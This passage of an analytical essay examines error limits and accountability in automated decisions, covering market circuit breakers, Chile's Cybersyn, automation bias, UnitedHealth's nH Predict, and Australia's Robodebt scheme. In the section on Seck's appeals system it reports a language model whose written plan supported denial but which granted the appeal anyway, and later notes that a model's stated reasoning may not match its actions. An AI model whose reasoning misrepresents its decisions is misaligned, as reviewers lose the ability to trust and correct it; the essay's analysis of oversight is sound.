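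Studies of China had similar results. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to news. The magnet effect can also pull prices upwards. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of Chinese shares that rose to their upper daily price limit during the collapse. On one measure, the pull of that limit was six times as strong once the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt.

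Exchanges dispute that this happens in the United States. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from their trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges, reports that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back just before the halts rather than rush to trade. The working group pointed out that on 11 March the index fell by 6.07% but did not reach the 7% trigger. On the four halt days it went on to fall by more than 7%, which the group took as a sign that the trigger had not drawn the index down.

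The evidence from these days can't settle the question. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening bell, including one on 16 March that came after a single second. Futures prices had already fallen as far as the overnight rules allowed, so most of the bad news had arrived before the stock market opened, and stock traders had little time to rush. The index approached the trigger gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours. The 20% trigger should frighten traders most, because it closes the market for the day, but it has never been reached, and the working group drew no conclusion about it.

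A halt may be worth having even if the magnet effect is real. Chen and his coauthors wrote in an earlier version of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), that the overall effect depends on why people trade. A halt harms a pension fund that needs to reduce its risk, but may protect speculators from their own mistakes. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that halts look better in models where some traders know more than others.

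One way to weaken the pull is to change what triggers the halt. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests using a level of volatility instead of a price. Chen would have regulators look for direct signs that trading has become disorderly. Both ideas make halts harder for traders to predict, but they also make it harder to check afterwards that the exchange was right to stop trading than when the trigger is a 7% fall.

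### A fixed limit in a changing market

Chen also advises setting the trigger in proportion to a market's normal volatility. South Korea's experience in 2026 supports this advice, because its fixed trigger halted trading repeatedly that year. Trading stops for 20 minutes when the country's main index, the Kospi, has been down at least 8% for one minute. Free Press Journal's *South Korea’s Kospi Halts Trading After 8% Plunge; SK Hynix Slides 12%* (2026) counts 13 halts between 2000 and 13 July 2026, seven of them in 2026. Another followed on 15 October, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026).

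The cause may be that Korean shares now move more. Two memory-chip makers account for about half of the index, and investors' hopes for artificial intelligence drive the share prices of both. *Wall Street is getting trampled by an AI sell-off* (Goldman and Towfighi, 2026) reports that the index fell by 10% on 23 June with no obvious trigger in the news. If the index has a daily standard deviation of 2%, the formula above predicts a fall of 8% about once in 60 years. At 4%, it predicts one about every 22 trading days. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so 60 years is too long, but a doubling of volatility can still make an emergency measure routine.

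Korea also has a milder rule, the sidecar, which stops only computer-driven sell orders and lasts five minutes. According to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026), it took effect at 10:23 a.m. on 7 July. The pause may have slowed the fall, but the full halt still followed at 1:51 p.m.

### Chile's escalation against the clock

A trading halt does not fix the cause of a fall in prices. That suits a market, where prices can recover by themselves, but when a benefits office has faulty software, someone has to repair it. In the early 1970s, Chile worked on a system that would give the people closest to a problem time to solve it, and would automatically alert their superiors if they failed.

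President Salvador Allende's government had taken over many companies and needed to know how they were doing. In 1971 it brought in Stafford Beer, a British consultant who studied how organisations regulate themselves, and his designs became Project Cybersyn. Factories would send a few figures every day by telex, a network of teleprinters, to a computer in Santiago.

The main figures were ratios. Suppose a plant makes 60 tonnes of cement, could make 80 with the workers and machines it has, and could make 100 if the government removed its bottlenecks. Its productivity is 60/80, or 0.75, and its overall performance is 60/100, or 0.6. The software followed each ratio over time and estimated whether a new reading reflected chance, a sudden change or the start of a trend, as control charts do in a factory.

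If an index left its normal range, the plant's manager would be told first and given a set time to correct it. If the index was still out of range at the deadline, the signal would go to the next level of management and then, if necessary, to the government. Managers could therefore solve problems without interference from above, but could not hide those they failed to solve in time.

Much of this remained a plan. The team got the telex network running, wrote software that analysed figures from some of the factories, and built a prototype control room with seven chairs and wall displays, but the government never ran the economy from that room. A simulator for testing economic policies remained experimental, and a scheme for citizens to signal their approval from home was never used. The telex network helped officials move supplies during a strike by truck owners in October 1972, but people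 wrote and answered the messages themselves. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project, leaving a careful design for timed escalation and very little evidence of how it would work.

The design's weak point is the time limit at each level. Suppose the example office's error rate rises from 3% to 4.6%, and the branch and then the region each get four weeks to deal with it. By the time the director hears about it, the office has made about 3,000 more wrong payments than planned. A shorter limit would escalate problems that the branch was about to solve. Managers could also avoid escalation by adjusting the figures they report, which is often easier than fixing the problem.

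### Can reviewers catch a wrong recommendation?

Benefit agencies, police forces and courts usually involve a person earlier, before each decision takes effect. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine. Others require that officials keep their discretion or that human oversight be "meaningful". A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to evade, because an official who approves every recommendation without reading it can satisfy the wording.

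Green's larger objection is that people are bad at checking a program's advice. He reviewed experiments published up to 2021, most of which used software much simpler than today's, so the evidence is dated. In these experiments, people often followed wrong advice even after training and explicit instructions to check it, a tendency known as automation bias. They also rejected good advice. Explanations of how a program reached its answer sometimes made people trust wrong answers more.

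Human oversight also performed poorly outside the laboratory. London police using live facial recognition judged three times as many matches to be correct as actually were. American judges often overruled software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

A reviewer can catch most of a program's mistakes and still make the results worse. Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60 of the 100 but also overturns 90 of the 900 that were right, so the total rises from 100 errors to 130. To reduce the total, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors has to overturn fewer than 60 of the 900 correct recommendations, or 6.7%. If a better program makes only 30 errors, the same reviewer catches 18 and has to overturn fewer than 18 of the 970 correct ones,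 or 1.9%. Reviewers therefore have to become more careful as the software improves, even though they have less reason to expect a mistake.

More recent evidence on discrimination is also discouraging. In an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published in 2025, about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one that did not. The decisions were hypothetical, but the participants' professional experience makes the result harder to dismiss than one from students.

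The best evidence on the other side comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child neglect see a computer's risk score for the family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong for a time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Green acknowledges this result but cites other evidence that faulty algorithms make experts' judgements worse.

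The difference may lie in what the reviewers knew. The Allegheny staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. The teacher in Massachusetts who noticed the wrong essay marks also knew her students. An officer who has only a face in a crowd and a computer's match has much less to go on. Green cites some experiments that support this reading, in which people made better use of a computer's advice when they had to record their own judgement before seeing it.

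### Limits on disagreement

How often people overrule the software is a poor measure of oversight. Green notes that under some European guidance, a process may count as fully automated if staff agree with the software too often. That amounts to a minimum rate of disagreement, which a clerk could meet by overturning decisions at random, and this would only add errors.

The American insurer UnitedHealth reportedly limited how far staff could depart from a program's forecasts. Its subsidiary naviHealth used the program, nH Predict, to forecast how many days an elderly patient would need in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the forecast, and later tightened the margin to 1%.

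This reverses the usual tolerance band, because it limits how far the staff may depart from the program and so counts their corrections as deviations but not the program's own mistakes. For a forecast of 20 days, 3% is about 14 hours and 1% is less than five. If the margin applied to each patient, a single extra day would exceed it. If it applied to a caseload of 50 such patients, or 1,000 forecast days, the staff could add 30 days at 3% and only ten at 1%. After that, they could keep one patient longer only by sending another home early. A tight margin could still make sense if the forecasts were nearly always right, but then staff would seldom want to depart from them and the insurer would hardly need a margin.

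UnitedHealth denied that the program decides coverage. It said the forecast is a guide that helps staff and families plan a patient's care, and that coverage follows the rules of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Both accounts could be partly true, since managers can treat a forecast as a target even when it is officially a guide.

Patients' families sued in November 2023. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let them argue that the insurer had broken its contracts, which said clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. He did not rule on whether the program had cut anyone's care short.

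### Software that refers doubtful cases to people

If reviewers can't look closely at every case, software might pick out the ones that need them. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, tested such a system on appeals against a health insurer's refusal to pay for treatment. The system gathers the evidence, reaches a ruling, and then looks for flaws in its own reasoning. Depending on how well the ruling holds up, it either takes effect or waits for a person's approval. A sample of the rulings that take effect without approval is checked later.

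Seck measures the system by its silent errors, which are wrong rulings that take effect without being flagged for review. This is a better measure than accuracy for an office that can correct the errors it knows about. A program with ten errors that all reach a competent reviewer may do less harm than one with three that nobody sees.

In 11 test cases, Seck compared the system with two common ways of instructing a language model, giving it a single prompt and having it write a plan first. His totals differ slightly from his case-by-case results, so the table gives both.

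| | Seck's system | Single prompt | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rulings, as Seck reports them | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Correct rulings, counted case by case | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Silent errors, as Seck reports them | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Silent errors, counted case by case | 0 | 6 | 7 |

The system's zero silent errors are weak evidence that it can tell which cases need review. In the case-by-case results, it held back seven of the 11 cases for approval, including both of its errors. If it had picked seven cases at random, it would have caught both errors 38% of the time. Only four rulings took effect without approval, and four correct rulings in a row are compatible with a true error rate as high as 53%. The comparison is also uneven because the instructions for the other two, as Seck describes them, offered four possible rulings and no option of asking for help, so any mistake they made was bound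 to be silent.

Seck, who designed the system and chose the test cases, says that 11 cases are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures. But one case shows a risk of using language models. The version that planned first correctly worked out that the patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, then granted the appeal anyway. A reviewer who read only the plan would have thought the ruling was sound.

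No human reviewers took part. A reviewer who is sent an error still has to recognise it, and one who sees seven held cases, five of them correct, may get used to approving them.

### Testing the reviewers first

Green would require agencies to show that their reviewers can oversee software effectively before buying it. In the first stage of this two-stage process, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency must justify in writing that an algorithm suits the decision. He thinks software is appropriate where the decision follows clear rules and tests have shown the program to be accurate. People should decide alone where the decision depends on judgement about an individual and the program is unreliable. In intermediate cases, the agency should combine people and software only if experiments show that they do better together than people do alone.

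Those experiments would start with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then move to the officials who would use the program. After launch, the agency would keep recording when staff overrule the program and whether they do so more often for some groups. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would review the justification and could refuse permission. Green bases this on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. He also hopes to make it harder for agencies to blame the reviewer when the system fails.

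Amsterdam did much of this with its welfare model. But when its council of benefit recipients called for an end to the project, the council had no power to end it. Green's second stage would have required someone's consent at that point.

The proposal would be expensive for a small agency. Suppose the invented office wants to know whether adding a reviewer cuts wrong decisions from 10% to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, it would need about 1,350 cases decided with a reviewer and as many without, all with known correct answers. A short trial also wouldn't show how a year of mostly correct recommendations affects reviewers' attention. The office could keep testing reviewers' attention by slipping cases with known errors into the normal queue and counting how many they catch.

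## Who answers for what a system does within its limits?

Even a reviewer who passes every test will let some wrong decisions through. As long as errors stay at or below 5%, the director of the invented office does not have to explain them to the minister. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify his conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

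Real arrangements often have only some of these parts. The governor of the Bank of England explains high inflation to the Chancellor but seldom faces a penalty for it. American states that make too many food-aid errors will have to pay an amount that depends on their error rate, however good their explanation. When results stay within a tolerance band, all the parts may be missing.

Suppose a fault in the office's software counts some people's wages twice, so 800 claimants are underpaid every month. With 3,000 other errors, the error rate is 3.8%, which is too low to require a report. Any of the 800 can appeal, and a tribunal can order the office to pay them. But the tribunal judges one decision at a time, and the minister looks at the error rate only when it exceeds 5%. The fault causes 9,600 underpayments a year, yet neither the tribunal nor the minister has to consider the fault itself.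 This is an accountability gap, in which harm occurs and nobody has to explain it or bear its consequences.

### Who could be asked to explain?

At least four people or organisations had a part in those underpayments, and each has a plausible excuse:

| Who | What they decided | What they can say |
|---|---|---|
| The minister | That up to 5% of payments may be wrong | The office chooses how to avoid mistakes |
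| The director | To buy the software and keep using it | Errors are within the limit, and the supplier wrote the code |
| The supplier | How to turn the benefit rules into code | The software passed the office's own tests |
| The official who approves payments | To accept the software's figure | She had four minutes per claim and no reason to doubt it |

All four excuses could be true. The director's is the weakest, because the office receives the complaints, can have the code corrected and owes the money. The others should answer for less. The minister should explain why 5% is defensible, the supplier should say whether it knew of the fault, and the official should say whether she had doubts and reported them. Settling these duties in advance makes it harder for each of them to blame the others. The director also needs a contract that lets the office inspect the code, or she may be unable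 to explain what went wrong.

### Three explanations of the gap

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. He argued that individuals remain responsible for what they contributed. He did not want to blame the person at the top for everything, or to blame only the organisation as a whole.

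In the 1990s the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to software, which often combines the work of many teams and companies. She added that people treat bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and let software companies own their products without accepting liability for them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* makes the related point that an automated decision can seem to have been made by no one.

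When many people contribute to a decision, an organisation can still make one person answer for it. Nine people vote on Britain's interest rate, but only the governor of the Bank of England signs the letter to the Chancellor when inflation is more than a percentage point off target. He can explain the result even though he did not cause all of it.

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We usually hold people responsible for what they can foresee and control. If a program derives its rules from data and keeps changing them in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them for the result, and that it makes no sense to blame the machine.

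Critics reply that people still choose to deploy a system they cannot predict, and have to justify that choice. An error limit strengthens this reply, because an office that has written down how many mistakes it will tolerate can't claim that it did not foresee any. With *x* at 0.8, the invented office turned away 500 entitled people a month. Nobody could have said which 500, but tests on past claims would have given a rough number.

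Matthias's argument is more convincing when a model fails in a way that no test had revealed. Even then, the agency can explain the failure, correct it and compensate the people it harmed, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it. She is comparing the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators with limited control over complex automated systems.

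A benefits official who approves hundreds of a program's recommendations a day could easily be blamed for errors she overlooked, since experiments suggest that people often miss a program's mistakes. Whether that blame is fair depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to refuse.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good test of these explanations because investigators later questioned nearly everyone involved. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, ran the scheme from 2015 to 2019 to recover money from people it suspected of under-reporting their earnings. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), describes the method.

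Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had a figure for the whole year. The computer divided that figure by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported. Many benefit recipients had irregular earnings, and as in Michigan, averaging could make them look as if they had hidden income. A man who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of his 13 fortnights on benefits.

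Before Robodebt, the department used averages only as a last resort. A compliance officer would usually contact the recipient and look for other evidence, such as an employer's records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to prove the average wrong. If he did not, or never replied, the department could demand the money back.

The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who got a letter in late 2016 might need payslips that were more than five years old. The system was designed to make recipients do the work of finding them. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* reports that the main efficiencies came from making individuals provide the information instead of requesting it from employers. The original plan called for 866,857 checks and savings of about $1 billion, or roughly $1,150 per check.

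### What did the 20% measure?

By late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week, according to Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*. About 20% of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing. At that rate, about 4,000 people a week had to look for old payslips to prove they had no debt.

Newspapers called this 20% figure a high error rate. The government replied that a letter asking for information was not an error, even if the recipient owed nothing. The Mandarin's *Centrelink's debt recovery system* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, agreed. In the 2017 report on the scheme, the Ombudsman wrote that the figure was in line with the earlier manual process and that people had "incorrectly referred to" it as an error rate.

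The Ombudsman had a point, since an agency that asks a question may get an innocent answer. But the figure was a poor measure of how many *debts* were false. Suppose 1,000 people receive letters and 500 owe nothing. If only 200 of those 500 can prove it, the department records that 20% of its letters led to no debt, and it raises 300 false debts. If instead only 200 people owe nothing and all can prove it, the department records the same 20% but raises no false debts.

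According to Computerworld, the Ombudsman also considered the debts accurate given the information the department had when it made each decision. By that standard, a false debt could count as accurate if the department had not seen the payslip that disproved it.

### The legal advice

The Department of Social Services received legal advice in 2014 that using averages to calculate benefits might not be consistent with the law. The budget proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

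The Ombudsman began investigating in January 2017. The NACC found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of Social Services, left the 2014 advice out of the department's answer to the Ombudsman's first request. The department later gave the Ombudsman both that advice and new advice from 2017. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, the new advice was wrong, and the lawyer who wrote it had been under pressure.

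In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. In a follow-up report two years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" on the 2017 recommendations, which aimed to make the system fairer and easier to use. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised the government that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then stopped raising debts based on averages alone, about five years after the first warning.

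### Findings, settlements and sanctions

By then the scheme had taken more than $750 million from almost 400,000 people, or about $1,900 each. In 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action, at a cost of $1.8 billion in repayments and compensation, according to The New Daily (2024). It also cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised (APRA, 2024).

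After a change of government, the Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023. Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes its description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to The New Daily (2023), the commission found that one minister, Stuart Robert, had defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. It found that another, Alan Tudge, had known by January 2017 that some debt notices were inaccurate and had made improvements, but would not consider stopping the scheme or changing it significantly.

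AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will share a further settlement of $475 million, an average of $3,800 each, due to be paid before the end of 2026.

In a sealed chapter of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to NACC: Morrison, who was social services minister when Cabinet approved the scheme, and five senior officials. NACC at first refused to investigate, saying that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose sanctions (quoted in IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*). An inspector then found that NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reconsidered the decision.

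NACC (2026) announced on 11 March 2026 that it had found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six. Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials in 2015, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared Morrison and the other three of corruption.

Both Withnell and Wilson had retired. The NACC did not refer them for prosecution because important admissions they made during its investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial, and the remaining evidence was too weak. The public service commissioner found that Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, committed 12 breaches, including failing to seek legal advice.

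Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that all the investigations that followed the Royal Commission are now complete. It quotes Felicity de Somerville, who called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The scheme had emptied her bank account of $11,500 in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Bovens's terms, officials and ministers eventually had to explain themselves, and two commissions judged them, but few faced serious consequences.

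### Which explanation fits Robodebt?

The division of responsibility among many people explains a good deal of what happened, because each group could assume that another had checked the law. NACC accepted that Morrison relied on his departments' advice. The scheme was one of 51 social services proposals in that year's budget, and the Cabinet committee worked mainly from summaries, in meetings that lasted four to six hours. According to NACC, officials in other departments must have understood that the savings depended on averaging, but they saw no problem with it.

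The Royal Commission judged Morrison more harshly than NACC did. It rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. Witnesses told NACC that compliance officers had long used averaging as a last resort, but NACC did not decide whether anyone had told Morrison this. NACC was looking for corruption, so its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. It wrote that a minister can be ultimately responsible for a misleading proposal without any personal failing. A minister who is responsible in that sense should at least have to explain how the proposal got through.

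Withnell told colleagues at the other department that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and the NACC found that he misled them intentionally. The number of people involved in the decision made it easier for such a statement to go unchallenged, but it does not explain a deception that one person carried out.

The responsibility gap has no bearing on Robodebt, because its software did not learn from data. It divided annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income, and anyone could have predicted the result by hand. Simple arithmetic has caused some of the worst failures so far, in Australia and Michigan, though agencies will increasingly use models that are harder to predict.

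Elish's explanation needs some adjustment because the scheme had removed most of the compliance officers' work, often leaving no junior official to blame. The person nearest to the computer was the recipient, and if he could not find his payslips, the department treated the debt as his fault.

### Tolerated errors and unlawful debts

Robodebt combined two failures that need different remedies, one of which was a tolerated error rate. The department and the Ombudsman both accepted that 20% of letters went to people who owed nothing, because the old process had produced the same rate, though nobody seems to have announced that this rate was acceptable. They gave less weight to the harm of sending 20,000 letters a week.

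The other failure was that the method was unlawful. The law required the department to assess what people had earned in each fortnight, and a yearly average could not establish that. A debt based only on an average was therefore unlawful even if the person had been overpaid, and reducing the rate from 20% to 1% would not have made the method legal.

The accountability gaps also differed. No forum was responsible for judging whether 20% was acceptable. Several were responsible for the legal question, including Cabinet, the Ombudsman and the courts, but officials kept information from some of them, and the government took years to change course. A lower error limit might have reduced the first problem but would not have affected the legal one. The 2017 public argument over whether 20% was an "error rate" may have distracted people from asking whether the department was allowed to average at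 all.

### Does a written limit make officials more accountable?

Publishing a limit arguably makes an agency easier to challenge. Agencies make mistakes whether or not they write down how many they will accept, but a published number gives people something specific to dispute. British MPs could call the 2.8% target for overpayments unambitious because the department had announced it. Because Congress had put penalty brackets in a statute, American researchers could show how often chance would move a state from one bracket to another.

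Robodebt supports this view. If the department had been required to state in 2015 what share of its debts could be false, and how it would find out, someone would have had to defend that number before the letters went out. Instead, the 20% became a public issue only after hundreds of thousands of people were involved.

But publishing a limit exposes only the errors counted towards it. The department could have promised that 99% of its debts would be accurate "on the information available", and it might well have kept that promise. Officials can also use a limit as a defence, by answering a complaint about one person's rent by saying that the total is within tolerance. A written limit therefore improves accountability if the measure includes the harm people suffer and staying within the limit never excuses an agency from explaining an individual case.

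### What have the remedies achieved?

Individual appeals can correct single decisions, but they have done little to fix the systems that produce them. In Michigan, most of the fraud penalties that nobody had appealed turned out to be wrong. In Australia, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases in 2017 that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings, and because the tribunal did not publish them, other recipients could not easily use them. The scheme continued for another two years.

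Complaints were also a weak signal. Computerworld reports that the Ombudsman received 241 complaints about Robodebt debts between November 2016 and January 2017, when the department was sending thousands of letters every working day. Appeals would be more useful if an agency that lost one had to search for every other case with the same fault. In the invented office, the first successful appeal over double-counted wages would then help all 800 claimants.

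Reasons help people decide whether to appeal. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who argues that institutions demand reasons from human officials because people are inscrutable and prone to error. It makes sense to require reasons for software's decisions too. Most recipients could check a reason like "We divided your yearly income by 26" against their own memory of the year. With a learned model, an agency may explain only in general terms how it built and tested the program. That might satisfy a court, but it would not tell a claimant which fact about her is wrong. Even a clear reason is useless if the notice never arrives, as happened to many people in Michigan, or if the claimant no longer has the payslip.

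An auditor can look for problems before any trigger is crossed. The Ombudsman did so in 2017, and his eight recommendations made the system easier to use, but he also approved an unlawful scheme, partly because officials misled him. The Royal Commission recommended how departments should respond to the Ombudsman, and NACC reports that the government has implemented those recommendations.

Auditors are harder to mislead if they take a sample of cases and decide each one again from the original evidence. Reviewers already do this for American food aid. If the Ombudsman had picked 500 debts at random and obtained the payslips from employers, he would not have had to rely on the department's assurances. If 30% of the debts had been false, his estimate would probably have been within about four percentage points of the true figure. Amsterdam had experts recheck cases for its welfare model and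 later stopped the project.

The Royal Commission proposed a permanent body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to IDM, that body did not yet exist when the NACC first declined to investigate. In March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in government (*NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, 2026).

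Public registers have achieved less so far. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki began listing some of their algorithms online and describing their purpose and data. Journalists and lawyers can use these lists to decide where to look, but there is little evidence that the lists have led to redress for the people affected. An ordinary entry for Robodebt would have added little to what newspapers were reporting by the end of 2016. Requiring the entry to state the legal basis for averaging would have made it more useful, because an official would have had to put her name to a claim that the 2014 advice called into question.

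Compensation without proof of fault reaches people who could never show which official made the mistake. When Australia cancelled every welfare debt based on averaged income, recipients no longer had to prove that their own debt was false. But that took a class action and years of pressure, and the latest payments are for a scheme that ended in 2019. A standing rule could work faster. New Zealand has compensated people for accidental injuries without proof of fault since 1974, though in return they generally give up the right to sue for those injuries. The same bargain at a benefits agency might get people paid sooner but prevent the court cases that expose bad practice, so claimants should probably keep the right to sue.

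A standing rule would also change how an agency sets its thresholds. Suppose the invented office had to pay £200 to everyone it wrongly refused. With *x* at 0.8, it would pay 500 people a total of £100,000 a month. When the director lowered *x* to 0.6, the bill would rise to £800,000 for 4,000 people, so harm that had fallen only on claimants would appear in her accounts. She would then have a reason to avoid wrongful refusals, but also not to look for them, so someone outside the office would have to count them.

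## Who should set the limits and have the power to change them?

The minister set the invented office's 5% limit, but Parliament, a regulator, the director, the claimants or a computer could have set it instead. They would probably have chosen different limits, because they have different information and are affected differently by the office's mistakes.

### Legislatures and regulators

A legislature has the best claim to set a limit that shifts losses from one group of people to another, because claimants and taxpayers both elect it and it has to debate the number in public. But legislators bargain over details and are slow to correct them. Congress reportedly added the delay for states with the highest food-aid error rates to win two senators' votes, and it has kept penalty brackets even though a state's bracket depends heavily on chance.

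An expert regulator can act on new evidence within months. After a national test showed lasting improvement in maths, Ofqual told exam boards to lower their grade boundaries that summer. A parliament could not sensibly vote on such changes every August. But a regulator cannot determine from expertise alone how many wrongful refusals are worth one prevented fraud, and if it deals with the same few companies for years, it may come to share their outlook. Britain divides responsibility for inflation between the Chancellor, who sets the target, and the Bank of England, which chooses the interest rate.

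### Operators

The organisation that runs a system knows it best and can change a limit overnight. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026), from a research lab of the bank Santander, shows how an operator might choose its own limits. Its protocol scores each job from 0 to 1 on four risks, such as the loss of staff's unwritten knowledge. Full automation is ruled out if any one risk scores 0.70 or more, or if the weighted average is 0.60 or more. The average rules out a job that scores 0.65 on all four risks, which would pass the first test.

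Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are more open about such decisions than most companies. They publish their weights, call them a matter of internal consensus, and say they are not official bank policy. They also say they fitted the 0.60 to their own four worked examples. But the four scores mostly measure danger to the bank. A customer's loss counts when it might damage trust or bring in a regulator, so a harm that customers never noticed would hardly affect the result.

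### The people affected

Claimants know things about errors that a total leaves out. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped to found risk analysis, distinguished two ways of valuing harm, one of which treats one person disabled for a year as a greater loss than 365 people disabled for a day each. Twelve wrong payments add the same amount to the invented office's error rate whether they go to one family or to twelve.

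*How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* recommends that public authorities make their analysis of errors understandable. People can't judge a limit if they have no idea how often the system fails.

Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) asked a representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany about software that predicts loan default, reoffending, health behaviour and suitability for a job. Most respondents underestimated how many errors the software makes, and would accept even fewer than they had estimated. They were not consistently stricter with software than with human experts. Unemployment and household income affected which errors people would accept in hiring and lending, as one would expect if they were imagining themselves as the applicant.

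A government that took its limit from such a poll would probably get one that neither software nor staff could meet. But the survey did not make people choose between fewer errors and something else they valued. Van der Veer and colleagues (2021) put that choice to two British citizens' juries of 18 people, who each spent five days comparing three AI systems. The more accurate a system was, the less it could explain its decisions. The jurors preferred accuracy for two medical uses, but for recruitment and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as highly, so some would accept more errors to get them.

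The juries show that members of the public can weigh errors against other concerns when they have the time and the facts, although thirty-six people cannot represent a country and the organisers chose the options. A panel of claimants alone would have a narrower view, because its members suffer from wrongful refusals but pay only a small part of the cost of fraud, which is a reason to add taxpayers. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients had too little power, since the city could overrule it.

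### An AI system under human direction

Software could test thousands of possible limits against past cases, which no committee has time to do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law for rules on delegating such work. Congress gives agencies power over subjects that the agencies understand better than its members do, but an agency may have aims of its own. Caputo thinks AI systems pose a similar problem.

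Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The agency must invite public comment and give its true reasons, so a court can check how it reached a decision even when the court can't tell whether the decision was right. Caputo applies these requirements to the threshold at which an AI company has to run a full safety evaluation. An AI system with clear guidance could research and propose the threshold, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. He also suggests that some critical risk thresholds may be too important to delegate without close human direction.

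The comparison between officials and language models is weakest when it comes to their reasons. A court can question officials and read their emails, but a language model's written reasoning may not match what it does. In the insurance appeal, for example, the model granted the appeal even though its own analysis supported denying it. Caputo hopes that research on how models work will eventually reveal more about a machine's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

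An intelligible principle can also be very loose, and American courts have hardly ever struck down a law for lacking one. "Keep errors as low as practicable" would probably qualify, but it doesn't specify whether a wrongful refusal is as bad as a wrongful payment or nine times as bad, which would leave the ratio to the program. A person has to choose that ratio first. The program could then show the director what happens at each value of *x*, but she would also need to choose which errors it counted.

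### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for permitted systems to "high-risk" uses, such as grading exams, screening job applicants or deciding who is eligible for welfare. The European Commission's *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to reduce risks until what remains is "judged to be acceptable". The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts its name on it.

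The article does not specify who makes the judgment, but in practice the provider makes it first, because it has to run the risk-management process. The provider must test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined in advance. For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, it also certifies its own compliance without an outside assessor. A national authority can disagree once the system is on the market.

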